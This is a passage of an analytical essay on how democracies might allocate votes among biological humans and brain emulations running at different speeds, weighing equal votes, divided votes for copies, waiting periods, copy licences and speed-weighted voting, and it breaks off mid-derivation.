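# Voting and representation for citizens who live at different speeds

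## Minds that run at different speeds, and why elections assume one speed

An emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has built one of a human being. If somebody does, it could run faster or slower than a human body allows. With a lot of hardware it could experience a year in an afternoon, and with very little it could take a century to experience a day. Emulations and biological humans (people living in human bodies at ordinary speed) might then share a country, obey the same laws and vote on the same days, but experience very different amounts of time between elections. Only a handful of authors have written directly about how such people should divide political power. Most of the relevant argument comes from general democratic theory, which was written with only one kind of voter in mind.

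*The Age of Em*, a book by the economist Robin Hanson (2016), describes what a society of brain emulations, which he calls "ems", might look like. An em is made by scanning a human brain, building a model with the same connections and running it on a fast computer. The em has the mental habits and style of the person scanned. "Digital mind" is a broader term for any mind running on a computer, including an AI that isn't a copy of a particular brain.

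### How an emulation gets its speed

Two kinds of time matter here. Calendar time is time by ordinary clocks, the same for everyone. Subjective time is time as the mind lives it. The speed factor, written *s*, connects them:

*subjective time = s × calendar time*

A biological human has *s* = 1. In Hanson's units a kilo-em has *s* = 1,000 and a milli-em has *s* = 0.001.

Chemistry sets the pace of a living brain, and no amount of money can change that pace by a factor of a thousand. An emulation runs in steps. At each step, the computer uses the stored state of every modelled neuron to calculate its state a moment later, then stores the result. If each step represents a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, a computer that completes 10,000 steps a second runs the mind at ordinary speed. One that completes 10 million runs it at *s* = 1,000, and one that completes ten runs it at *s* = 0.001.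 The sequence of states is the same each time, so an emulation living in a virtual world that kept pace with it could not tell from the inside which computer it was on.

How fast digital minds could run depends on hardware. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out that computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and conclude that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, probably from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. A kilo-em would then cost about as much to run as a thousand emulations at *s* = 1, and a milli-em would cost about a thousandth as much as one.

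The cost of running an emulation is not proportional to its speed at very low or very high speeds. Katja Grace, who gathered figures on the brain's memory and computing capacity for Hanson's book, explains the lower limit in *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (2015). Doubling an emulation's speed roughly doubles the computing it needs, but the memory that stores its brain stays the same size. Slowing down therefore saves money only until memory becomes the main expense. Hanson used Grace's figures to estimate that the slowest worthwhile speed is between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle guess of one ten-billionth. A milli-em, which runs at a thousandth of human speed, is well above that range. At the fast end, Shulman and Bostrom expect each further increment of speed to cost more as hardware nears its technological limits.

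Speed depends partly on money, so *s* is more like income than age. Hanson expects kilo-em speed to be typical for working emulations, with managers and programmers running fast, and expects old emulations to retire to slow speeds because doing so is very cheap. An emulation could also change speed by moving to different hardware. Any political rule based on *s* therefore depends on something citizens can buy or sell, or their employers can choose.

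Running faster is different from making copies or living longer, though the three are easily confused, and Shulman and Bostrom rightly treat speed and copying under separate headings. One emulation at *s* = 1,000 lives a thousand subjective years in a single calendar year. A thousand copies at *s* = 1 live the same total in one calendar year, while one emulation at *s* = 1 takes a thousand calendar years. The first two cases require similar amounts of computation, although the copies need a thousand times the memory. With one vote per person and an election every four years, the fast emulation casts at most one vote in its calendar year, the copies cast a thousand votes at the same election, and the long-lived emulation votes 250 times over a millennium.

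Copying also raises a question about identity that speed does not. A copy starts with exactly the original's memories and then has its own experiences, and Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one. A fast emulation is clearly one person with one continuous life. That life may be long, but Hanson thinks that minds grow inflexible with experience and that emulations would therefore stop being competitive workers within a few subjective centuries.

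### A four-year term at different speeds

Terms of office, voting ages and residence requirements are all measured in calendar time. Legislators have never had to say which kind of time they meant, because every voter so far has had *s* = 1.

The subjective length of a four-year term depends on *s*. At *s* = 10 it lasts 40 subjective years, most of an adult life under one government. At *s* = 1,000 it lasts 4,000 years, which is longer than the time since the first democracies in Greece. At *s* = 0.001 it lasts about 35 hours. A 15-hour polling day would last more than a year and a half for a kilo-em and 54 seconds for a milli-em. A six-week campaign would last an hour for the milli-em. A voting age of 18 also becomes ambiguous, since a mind at *s* = 1,000 lives 18 subjective years in under a week.

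Hanson's other estimates make the fit worse. A kilo-em would complete a career of a few subjective centuries in a few calendar months, so its whole career could fall between two elections. Hanson also guesses, by rough extrapolation from earlier economic eras, that the age of emulations might last only a year or two of calendar time, so a parliament elected just before it began could still be sitting when it ended. The problem doesn't depend on this guess, because a kilo-em facing 4,000 subjective years between elections has the same complaint however long the era lasts.

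A made-up electorate helps compare the possible remedies. It has a million biological humans, a thousand fast emulations and ten thousand slow, retired emulations.

| Group | Citizens | *s* | Four-year term as lived | Subjective years the whole group lives per calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological humans | 1,000,000 | 1 | 4 years | 1,000,000 |
| Fast emulations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 years | 1,000,000 |
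| Slow retired emulations | 10,000 | 0.001 | about 35 hours | 10 |

The fast emulations are about one citizen in a thousand, yet they live half of the country's subjective time. The retirees outnumber them ten to one but as a group live only ten subjective years per calendar year. By Hanson's proportional rule, the fast group costs as much to run as a million emulations at human speed, and the retirees cost as much as ten. These sizes are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not a forecast. Hanson expects a far more lopsided world, in which biological humans live comfortably on the margins of a society of emulations.

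Which column should count depends on what votes are for, and the possible answers here come from general democratic theory, not from writing about emulations. One answer is that votes protect interests, because a government that can lose office has a reason not to trample on the people who can remove it. Another is that votes express equal standing, because giving each adult exactly one publicly recognises that no citizen ranks below another. A third is that voting helps a society reach good decisions, by drawing on what many people know and making them argue it out. These purposes mostly support the same rule when all voters live at the same speed, but they can support different rules when speeds vary. A kilo-em lives through 4,000 subjective years in one term, so protecting interests might require speed-weighted voting, meaning votes in proportion to *s*, which Hanson thinks feasible. But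 that assumes subjective time measures what a person has at stake, which is disputable. Equal standing supports one vote each. The aim of good decisions could support either rule, since the kilo-em has had centuries to study the question but may also have drifted a long way from everyone else's concerns.

### How far brain emulation has come

All this is a long way off, as far as anyone can tell. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it. A simulation matches the brain's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing the internal causal processes behind them, at some chosen level of detail. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the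 memory or report that there was none. The difference matters for citizenship because only the emulation looks like a continuation of the person who kept the diary.

An emulation needs recordings of a brain's activity, a map of its wiring and a working model built from both. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had individually recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at the same time. The nearest attempt covered about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain. Complete wiring maps existed only for small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest mapped human sample was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its neurons.

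The largest finished wiring diagram, by number of neurons, is still a fly's. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes this map of a male fruit fly, which Google Research and the Janelia Research Campus published with collaborators in September 2026. The map has over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many, and Januszewski and Jain write that modelling it "remains out of reach".

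Working models have attracted more excitement than their results justify. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced it had "uploaded" a fly, but its technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. The team linked an existing model of about 140,000 fly neurons to an existing simulated body and passed signals between them every 15 milliseconds. The simulated fly walks towards food, stops to groom itself and eats. But a handful of output neurons steer movement routines the team had trained separately, and the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger.

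Within weeks, Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a fly body and trained the combination to walk. This weakens the video as evidence, since a convincing walk evidently does not require a fly's brain. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's fly was not a full copy.

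Stanford's Digital Brain Project, the newest large project on the human brain, launched on 2 November. Its researchers plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years (*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, The Transmitter, 2026). These scans cannot pick out single neurons, so by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition the model would presumably be a simulation, however well it predicted a person's brain activity.

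Forecasts of when brain emulations will arrive are imprecise. Hanson wrote that cheap emulations might arrive within perhaps a century. MxSchons, the company that coordinated the 2025 report, writes in its *Press & Media* that faithful models of small animals' brains, those with under a million neurons, look increasingly plausible, potentially within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars at most.

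*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 people, including AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters, in February and March 2025 about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that such a system would exist by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Respondents thought brain simulations, including whole-brain emulations, were the most likely type to be capable of experience in principle (88%, against 70% for machine-learning systems). But they gave brain simulations only a 15% chance of coming first, against 50% for machine learning. If they are right, the first fast minds to raise these questions are more likely to be AI systems than copies of people. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important, so the dates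 are less reliable than the ordering of the types.

The same respondents expected public support for full civil rights for digital minds to remain limited in the decade after the first one appears. Whether an emulation would be conscious and whether any state would enrol one as a citizen are separate disputes, and the second may be harder to win. Questions about speed and voting arise only if both points are granted, so the rest of this report assumes that emulations are conscious and are citizens.

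## One citizen, one vote at any speed

The simplest rule gives every citizen one vote, whether they experience 4,000 years or 35 hours between elections. In the example electorate, the million biological humans would cast 98.9% of the 1,011,000 votes, the ten thousand slow retirees 1.0% and the thousand fast emulations 0.1%. The fast emulations live about half of the country's subjective time, so this rule gives them roughly one five-hundredth of the voting power they would have if votes were allocated by subjective time.

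Defenders of the rule can accept that arithmetic and still deny that the rule is unfair. In their view, a vote reflects a person's standing as a citizen, not how much that person lives through.

### Votes as a mark of equal standing

Present-day elections fit this view. An 18-year-old and a 90-year-old have one vote each, although the 18-year-old will probably live with the result for decades longer. A tenant facing eviction gets no extra vote on housing law. *Plurality*, a book on technology and democracy, gives company shareholders and the European Union as examples of weighted voting, but those weights belong to shares and countries rather than to individual citizens. However, Britain gave some graduates and business owners a second vote until Parliament ended the practice in 1948.

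The philosopher Thomas Christiano defends equal votes in *The Constitution of Equality*. Christiano's *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011) restates the argument, which starts from the fact that people disagree about justice, including about what treating one another as equals requires. If the state acted on one side's theory, everyone else would have to trust that they were being treated as equals. So a society has to treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see, which Christiano calls public equality. An equal say in collective decisions achieves this, because even a citizen who hates the result can see that nobody else's vote counted for more.

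Niko Kolodny's *Rule Over None II* (2014), by contrast, defends democracy as part of what makes people social equals, with nobody ranking above anybody else, and expressly not because it gives people what they want. Sharp (2023) explains in a review that Kolodny's later book treats the claim against being subordinate to others as separate from any claim to a better life.

Neither Christiano nor Kolodny discusses emulations, but both arguments extend to them fairly naturally. Weighting votes by speed would assume that time lived is what counts, which is the kind of disputed claim that Christiano wants to keep out of the basic rules. A kilo-em's complaint about spending 4,000 subjective years under one government concerns how its life goes, and may be a good reason for more frequent elections. But on Kolodny's view it doesn't justify giving the kilo-em a thousand votes to a neighbour's one,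 because that would make the neighbour its inferior.

Counting heads equally also has a practical defence. In a 1994 essay that Econlib quotes, the political theorist Jon Elster observes that the rich, the old, the educated, the nobility and men have all claimed to be inherently superior. When many groups compete on quality, he concludes, "only quantity can emerge as a peaceful focal-point solution". A focal point is an outcome that rivals can settle on without agreeing who is right. Emulations would bring new claims of this kind. Fast ones could cite centuries of study, slow ones could cite the many calendar years they have lived through, and biological humans could say they were there first.

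The extension is weakest where the theories assume that citizens are alike. Christiano writes that equal votes are particularly suitable where people have roughly equal stakes in how their society develops. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so unequal stakes would not refute the rule, but they would remove Christiano's clearest case for it. Christiano also holds that a group of significant size that almost never gets its way lacks public equality, even if all its members vote. A thousand fast emulations with 0.1% of the vote look like such a minority, if a thousand people who live half the country's subjective time count as significant. But Christiano favours partial autonomy or strong consultation rights as remedies, not extra votes.

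Fast emulations could also influence politics in ways other than voting. Kolodny's ideal is an equal opportunity to influence decisions, but a six-week campaign gives a kilo-em 115 subjective years to write, organise and lobby, while a biological human has only the six weeks. By that standard, equal votes would, if anything, leave fast emulations with too much influence.

### How to buy a thousand votes

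Differences in speed alone, then, do not rule out equal voting. Copying is a much more serious problem. Hanson thinks speed-weighted voting is feasible but writes that one em one vote "works badly". His summary of the politics chapter does not explain why, but his cost estimates suggest a reason.

Suppose a citizen who can afford to run one mind at *s* = 1 spends the same money on about 1,000 copies at *s* = 0.001, or milli-ems. If each copy is a citizen, that money now supports 1,000 votes instead of one. Polling day lasts under a minute for a milli-em, but that is enough time to cast a vote the original had already decided on. The money that runs one of the example's fast emulations at *s* = 1,000 would run a million milli-ems, as many voters as there are biological humans. Two fast emulations who did this would control about two-thirds of all votes.

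The cost of memory, which does not fall with speed, limits the scheme. A rough formula, which is not Hanson's, shows where the limit starts to matter. Let *m* be the speed at which storing a mind costs as much as running it. The money that runs one mind at *s* = 1 then supports

*N = (1 + m) / (s + m)*

copies at speed *s*. Hanson's estimates of the slowest worthwhile speed can stand in for *m*. Even at the top of his range, one millionth, *N* is 999 for milli-ems, so memory barely affects the example.

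The cost of memory matters more for copies that hardly run at all. A citizen could keep copies in storage for the whole four-year term and wake each one for a single subjective minute to vote. A mind at *s* = 1 lives through about 2.1 million minutes in a term, so if storage were free, the money needed to run it for that term would buy 2.1 million votes. At Hanson's middle guess for *m*, one ten-billionth, storage costs almost nothing and the number hardly changes. At one millionth, it falls to about 680,000. The cost of memory therefore limits how many votes a person can buy, but the limit is far too high to protect an election.

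These copies would probably vote together, at least at first, since each starts with the original's opinions. Hanson calls all the copies of one human a clan. He expects members of a clan to trust one another more than family members do, and clans to act as political units. He also expects most work to be done by "spurs", copies made at the start of a working day and ended or retired at the end of it. A kilo-em would experience 625 subjective days during a 15-hour polling day. If it made one spur a day, 625 people with its memories would come and go before the polls closed, each with an apparent claim to a vote.

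Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that AI systems might one day qualify as persons in the political sense. They see a difficulty in applying "one person, one vote" to such systems, because the principle presupposes that persons are discrete and easy to count. If a mind can duplicate itself and later merge the duplicates back into one, it is unclear how many persons it is, and they leave open how many votes it should have.

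Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of minds. Their argument covers AI systems as well as emulations and applies at any speed, though slow copies make the votes cheaper. Suggested fixes include divided votes and waiting periods, which modify the voting rule, and licences, which regulate the making of minds.

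### Divided votes

Shulman and Bostrom's 2020 paper suggests that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong thread about democracy among emulations, one commenter describes a version in which everyone starts with one vote and splits their voting power with any copy they make. The total stays the same, and the political balance changes only when somebody changes their mind.

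This rule removes the advantage of the scheme above. The citizen with 1,000 milli-ems still controls one vote, now divided into thousandths. It also stops people from gaining votes by copying themselves just before an election and merging afterwards. Shulman and Bostrom justify such rules by asking what biological humans would accept if they had the same powers. They expect that if people could make exact duplicates of themselves at will, constitutions would change to stop elections going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", and a rule that humans would accept for themselves may be fair to digital minds too.

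That justification is convincing on the day of the copying, when both minds remember deciding to do it and agree on most questions. It becomes weaker as the copies live apart, which happens sooner for fast copies. Two kilo-ems who split just after an election have led separate lives for 4,000 subjective years by the next one. They may have different friends, jobs and politics, yet each has half a vote. If there were a thousand copies, each would have a thousandth. Christiano's test for equality was that citizens can see the state treating them as equals, and an adult with a thousandth of a vote can see that it doesn't. Two milli-ems who split on the same day would have lived apart for only 35 subjective hours by the next election and would have little to complain about. A permanently divided vote therefore suits slow copies, who remain nearly the same person for decades, but wrongs fast ones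 within weeks. Dividing the vote is also hard to defend if an employer made the copies without asking.

In Hanson's world, the rule would concentrate power in a way its supporters may not intend. He expects about 1,000 clans to earn most wages. If each clan began with one scanned citizen, the clans would have about 1,000 votes in total, even if they had billions of members, and biological humans would easily outvote them.

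Minds that inherit no vote do worst when votes are divided among copies. An emulation of a citizen takes over that citizen's vote or a share of it, but an AI system that copies no particular brain has nobody to inherit from, and neither does the emulation of a foreigner. If the total number of votes is fixed, such a mind gets none unless a citizen gives up a share. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, describe a similar case, which they call wrongful disenfranchisement. Emma, an AI with a mind much like an adult human's, must live under laws and social rules but has no vote or other say over them. The state could issue Emma a new vote, but then a company could create a million votes by making a million Emmas. Dividing votes solves this problem for copies but not for other new minds.

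### Waiting periods

Another commenter in *Ideas wanted* would give copies a full vote after a moderate delay, so they have time to diverge. Similarly, parents can have children and teach them their values, but the children cannot vote for 18 years.

Like the voting age, the delay before a copy can vote could be measured in calendar or subjective time. Eighteen calendar years would be 18,000 subjective years for a kilo-em. If Hanson's guess is right, that delay would also outlast the whole age of emulations, so no copy would ever vote. Eighteen subjective years would pass within days for a kilo-em but would take a milli-em 18,000 calendar years.

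Under the subjective clock, slowing a copy down no longer makes its vote cheaper, because running a mind through 18 subjective years takes about the same computation at any speed. Eighteen years is about 9.5 million minutes, so a first vote costs millions of times more than it would with a copy that wakes for one minute to vote. However, the copy may pay this cost itself. Hanson expects wages slightly above the cost of running an emulation, and a copy that earns enough to pay for its own computation costs its maker nothing while it waits. The delay would stop somebody from buying an election next month, but not a large firm or clan that plans far ahead.

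Time does not guarantee that copies diverge, either. As a reply in the thread points out, designers could make emulations that do not change, and there would be pressure to do so because such emulations would be politically useful. The state could test for divergence instead, but the commenter who suggested the delay thought a required percentage of difference would be too easy to hack. Another objected that if a government dictates how copies must differ from the original so that they vote differently, it might as well drop the voting and set the policy itself. These are forum comments, not worked-out proposals, but the last objection seems to me decisive against any test based on opinions.

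Testing minds is also disrespectful in a way that waiting is not. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that making prospective citizens take a test of their mental capacities before they could vote would insult them, even if almost everyone passed. They are writing about tests for sentience, but a copy whose vote depended on a scan for originality would have much the same complaint.

Making new minds wait to vote also undermines equality. Christiano gives the example of a law that bars one blameless citizen from an election or two, and considers even this a clear enough violation of public equality to justify overturning the law. A waiting period for all new minds is easier to defend than a ban on one person, and children already have to wait. But children wait because they are immature, whereas a copy of a 50-year-old remembers voting for decades and loses the vote only because of how it was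 created.

For Emma, though, a waiting period is much better than a divided vote, because she needs only time and not an ancestor with a vote to share. The same is true of the million Emmas a company might make, so a waiting period treats new minds fairly by letting the electorate grow as fast as anyone can afford to make them.

### Licences to copy

The remaining option keeps one full vote for every person and limits how many people anyone can make. Shulman and Bostrom mention two such limits, as rules for reproduction in general. Makers might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or the state might issue a limited number of permits.

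For elections, the quota matters more than the bond. A bond only raises the price of a vote, since anyone rich enough to post a thousand bonds could still make a thousand voters. A quota limits the number of new voters, but it lets whoever allocates the permits influence who the future voters are. A government could pack the electoral roll by granting permits to its supporters. Giving every citizen the same number of permits would avoid this, and would also amount to a limit on family size.

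Licences fit the equal-standing argument better than the other fixes do. That argument applies only to people who exist, so refusing to let somebody make a thousand copies creates no second-class citizens. Licences can also treat copies and wholly new minds alike, so a licensed Emma would have the same vote as anyone else.

Minds that people create despite legal limits are a problem for equal voting. A commenter in the LessWrong thread expects that if each copy gets a vote, legal copying will become very scarce, while anyone rich enough to run copies will still want them. The commenter predicts either a huge disenfranchised majority of unlicensed copies, or an illegal underworld that the government represses brutally because it must give full rights to every copy it admits. Bostrom and Shulman hold that how a mind came into existence does not affect its moral status, but they allow that practical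 reasons could still justify limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, to reduce the incentive to make them. Even if this worked, it would penalise the copies, who did nothing wrong.

A cleverer penalty proposed in the thread would transfer to an illegal copy the legal rights of whoever made it, including their vote and property. But the original and the copy are the same in every respect the maker cares about, as a commenter notes, so it is unclear who has lost anything. And if somebody makes 100 copies before being caught, the vote is again divided, this time along with the property. Each copy gets a hundredth of both, and its share of the property may be too little to live on.

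Licensing would also conflict with how Hanson expects emulations to work. If spurs that last a subjective day or less do most of the work, requiring a permit for each copy would stop the economy. A permit that took one calendar month to process would keep a kilo-em waiting for 83 subjective years. A workable law would probably let people make short-lived copies freely but deny them the vote, and require permits only for copies that meant to stay. This would combine a waiting period for spurs with a licence for everyone else, and officials would need to be able to tell the two kinds of copy apart.

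### Counting the voters

All of these rules depend on knowing who exists. Equal voting has the advantage that the state doesn't need to measure anyone's speed, but it does need to count minds accurately, which may be almost as intrusive. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. They suggest that a digital mind could search a machine, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of the search. Hanson is more doubtful, writing that strong global coordination could regulate copying, but only with strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

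Online services already have a small version of the problem, because one person can open thousands of accounts. Computer scientists call the remedy proof of personhood, a check that gives each human only one credential, ideally without revealing who they are. These checks generally rely on the body. Some scan the iris, and others require everyone to attend gatherings at the same hour, because a body can be in only one place at a time.

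An emulation has no iris to scan, and secrets can't distinguish it from its copies, because a copy knows every password and private fact that the original knew at the moment of copying. Checks that everyone takes at the same time fail because of speed as well as copying. Suppose each applicant must talk to an examiner online during the same hour. A kilo-em would experience that hour as 1,000 hours. It could hold hundreds of conversations at once, answering each examiner while the others were speaking, and collect hundreds of credentials without making a single copy. A milli-em would experience the hour as 3.6 seconds and would fail to get even one credential.

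A better check would tie each credential to a tamper-resistant chip, which could hold a key that nobody can read out. The machine running the mind would need that chip in order to vote. But this certifies only the chip, so somebody still has to confirm that exactly one mind is using it, that the mind has no other credential, and that it is a person and not a program imitating one. Emulations also move between machines, so the credential would have to move with them and stop working on the old machine at the same moment.

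Each voting rule also has its own requirements. Divided votes require a family tree for every emulation, with a record of each copying and who consented to it. Waiting periods require a start date. If the period is counted in subjective time, the state must also log the copy's speed from then on, even though the number of votes doesn't depend on speed. Licences require a search for unregistered minds. All of these systems need a rule for mergers, because two people with a vote each can become one person.

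## Votes in proportion to subjective time

Equal voting is vulnerable to copying because a copy that hardly runs costs almost nothing and still gets a whole vote. Speed-weighted voting takes that bargain away by making each citizen's votes equal to their speed factor:

*votes = s*

A biological human keeps one vote, a kilo-em gets 1,000 votes and a milli-em gets a thousandth of a vote. Hanson writes that speed-weighted voting "seems feasible, although it requires intrusive monitoring". This statement leaves open how officials would measure speed and over what period, so the variants and calculations that follow are not Hanson's.

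### Why speed might earn votes

In the LessWrong thread *Ideas wanted*, a commenter asked whether a mind running at ten times human speed should have ten times the voting power, because a four-year term of government would last 40 subjective years for it. Someone replied that one vote each is already imperfect, since people differ in how well they decide and in how much a policy helps or harms them. They also warned that handing out unequal votes carelessly could make corruption much worse.

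A developed theory supports the point about costs and benefits, although it was not written with emulations in mind. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A stake is the difference a decision makes to how well somebody's life goes. Money is at most part of it, and feeling strongly about an issue is not enough. Under this principle, votes should be equal when stakes are roughly equal, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey think they are in general elections. That is a reasonable assumption about people who all have *s* = 1, but it is much less obvious when one voter will live 4,000 years under the winner and another will live 35 hours.

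Defenders of the principle appeal partly to respect. When stakes are very unequal, they argue, equal votes are disrespectful to those with the most to lose, who must submit to people the result barely affects. They also argue that the principle extends personal autonomy. People already decide alone what to think, because nobody else has a stake in it, and towns already settle matters that affect only the town.

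Brighouse and Fleurbaey also prove that, in a vote between two options, the option with the greater total benefit wins if each voter's weight equals the difference the choice makes to their interests and everybody votes for the option that is better for them. This is because the total weight on each side equals the total gains on that side. Officials need to know only the size of each voter's stake, since the votes show which option each voter gains from.

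If wellbeing adds up by subjective year, which is disputable, speed-weighted voting can produce better results than equal voting. Suppose a law would make each subjective year one unit better for a kilo-em, which runs at 1,000 times human speed, and one unit worse for each of 900 biological humans. Over a four-year term, the kilo-em would gain 4,000 units and the humans would lose 3,600 in total. The law would fail by 900 votes to one under equal voting but pass by 1,000 to 900 under speed-weighted voting.

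But the theorem also allows extra weight for gains to people who are badly off, which can change the result. Suppose a subjective year were equally good for everyone, and the state took the square root of each person's total wellbeing over the term before comparing the options. Stakes would then grow with the square root of *s*. The kilo-em would have about 32 votes against the humans' 900, and the law would fail.

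This argument doesn't give people more votes for being wise. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject John Stuart Mill's plan to give educated people extra votes, because expertise gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. They are happy for experts to gain influence by persuading voters with good reasons. A kilo-em's centuries of study could therefore help it persuade other voters, but wouldn't entitle it to more votes.

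### One weight for every decision

The proportionality principle supports speed-weighted voting less than it appears to, because stakes change from one decision to the next. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want a separate set of weights for every pair of options. Angell and Huseby (2020) likewise argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* that a person's weight should depend only on how much the decision at hand affects them.

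In one example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters a great deal to one person, who supports it, and slightly to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If votes are weighted separately for each decision, according to how much it matters to each voter, all three pass.

Suppose that one of these people is a kilo-em and the other two are biological humans. Speed-weighted voting gives the kilo-em 1,000 of the 1,002 votes, so its own proposal passes and the two that matter most to the humans fail. A fixed weight of *s* matches people's stakes only when a decision affects everyone at a steady rate per subjective hour, as a rule about working conditions might. It matches them poorly in a vote on flood defences for a town full of biological humans. A state could use speed weights for some ballots and equal votes for others,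 but whoever chose the rule for each ballot would often determine the result.

Goodin and Tanasoca, whose view Angell and Huseby reject, would instead give everyone the same fixed amount of voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. When citizens live at different speeds, this leaves open whether to give that amount per calendar year, which is a form of equal voting, or per subjective year, which is a form of speed-weighted voting.

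Another defence of speed weights, from a comment in the LessWrong thread, does not depend on stakes. The idea is that an election is a way to learn who would win a civil war without fighting one. On that view, a rule that gives 0.1% of the vote to the people who live half the country's subjective time is dangerous if those people could win by other means. Speed weights would probably match real power better, since speed costs money and helps in most contests. One objection, also from the thread, is that refining the weights gives everyone the new goal of raising their own, and pursuing it could become as wasteful as open conflict.

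### What the weights do to the example electorate

The rule can also use a gentler weight than *s* itself. One version caps the weight, for example at ten votes, and another uses the square root of *s*. These are the shares in the example electorate of a million biological humans, a thousand fast emulations at *s* = 1,000 and ten thousand slow retirees at *s* = 0.001:

| Votes per citizen | Biological humans | Fast emulations | Slow emulations |
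|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal voting) | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| *s*, capped at 10 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0.001% |
| Square root of *s* | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0.03% |
| *s* | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0005% |

Under the plain linear rule, biological humans and fast emulations each have a million votes as a group, and the retirees have ten in total. If each group voted as a bloc, any two could outvote the third, so all three would be equally powerful. Brighouse and Fleurbaey discuss this gap between voting weight and power and think it unimportant in large electorates. It could still matter among emulations if clans vote together.

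Square-root weights have been studied seriously as a rule for delegates who represent groups of different sizes, such as countries in a union. In *On the Democratic Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015) find that delegates should have votes in proportion to the square root of their group's population if the aim is to give every individual equal influence and people's preferences are independent. But when opinion divides along group lines, votes in direct proportion to population quickly become fairer.

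Applying this result to individual emulations would be a mistake, because a kilo-em is one voter and not a constituency of a thousand. Even if we count the thousand subjective years it lives in each calendar year as a kind of population, those years all belong to one person with one set of opinions. That is closer to the polarised case, where the finding of Kurz and colleagues points to plain proportionality.

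### Speed now, speed before or speed to come

An emulation can change its speed, so the law must say when *s* counts.

Speed on polling day is the easiest measure to check and also the easiest to abuse. A citizen who normally lives at *s* = 1 could multiply their vote by a thousand by running at *s* = 1,000 throughout a 15-hour polling day. The extra computing would cost about 43% of what they spend on running in a four-year term. If officials measured speed during a single known minute, the citizen could run at *s* = 1,000,000 for that minute, at just under half the cost of a term, and have as many votes as all the biological humans in the example.

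On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson suggests that brief bursts of speed might be cheap on suitable hardware if an emulation's machine can absorb some extra heat. Longer bursts might require moving to a different machine, with substantial switching costs. A short measuring window therefore makes cheating cheaper, because the voter has to buy less computing and may not need to move.

Average speed since the last election is much harder to exploit. It equals the subjective time a citizen has lived during the term, divided by the length of the term. The citizen who speeds up for polling day has an average of 1.43 and gets 1.43 votes, which matches the average speed they paid for. Using the average also stops people from gaining votes by copying themselves just before the poll, as long as officials count each hour of running only once. If a copy inherited the original's record of running time,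 copying would still double the vote.

The drawback is that the average reflects only past speeds. A kilo-em that retires to *s* = 0.001 a month before the election would still have about 980 votes, although it would live only 35 hours of the coming term. Spurs, the short-lived working copies, are another problem, because many of the hours lived during a term would belong to spurs that ended before polling day. The state could ignore those hours, which would shrink the emulations' share, or credit them to whoever made the spurs, which would give large clans votes on behalf of people who no longer exist.

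Expected speed over the coming term fits the argument from stakes best, because a new government affects only the time people have yet to live. Surprisingly, it can also greatly reduce the voting weight of fast workers. A kilo-em with 200 subjective years of work left would finish its career in about 73 calendar days. If it then retired to *s* = 0.001, it would live about 200 subjective years during the term, an average speed of 50. If all the fast emulations in the example were in that position, they would have 4.8% of the vote instead of half. Younger emulations would replace them at work and live through most of the term at full speed, but they would not exist yet on election day.

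Weighting votes by forecast speed would also encourage citizens to overstate how fast they will run. The state could require them to pay for their computing in advance, or reduce their voting weight at the next election if they ran slower than they had declared. The second penalty would do little to deter a kilo-em near retirement.

Of these versions, the average speed since the last election seems the best compromise. It measures slightly the wrong thing, but it measures something that has already happened, and a citizen who speeds up only on polling day gains no more votes per extra subjective hour than one who runs faster throughout the period.

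### Why only a linear weight resists splitting

Square-root and capped weights fail for the same reason that equal voting does, even though they account for differences in speed without letting fast minds dominate. This argument assumes that the cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed.

Let *w(s)* be the number of votes the law gives a mind at speed *s*. The money that runs one mind at speed *s* will also run *n* copies at speed *s/n*, and those copies have *n × w(s/n)* votes between them. Splitting gains nothing if this total is no greater than *w(s)*. Merging the copies back into one fast mind gains nothing if the total is no smaller. Both conditions hold only if

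*w(s) = n × w(s/n)*

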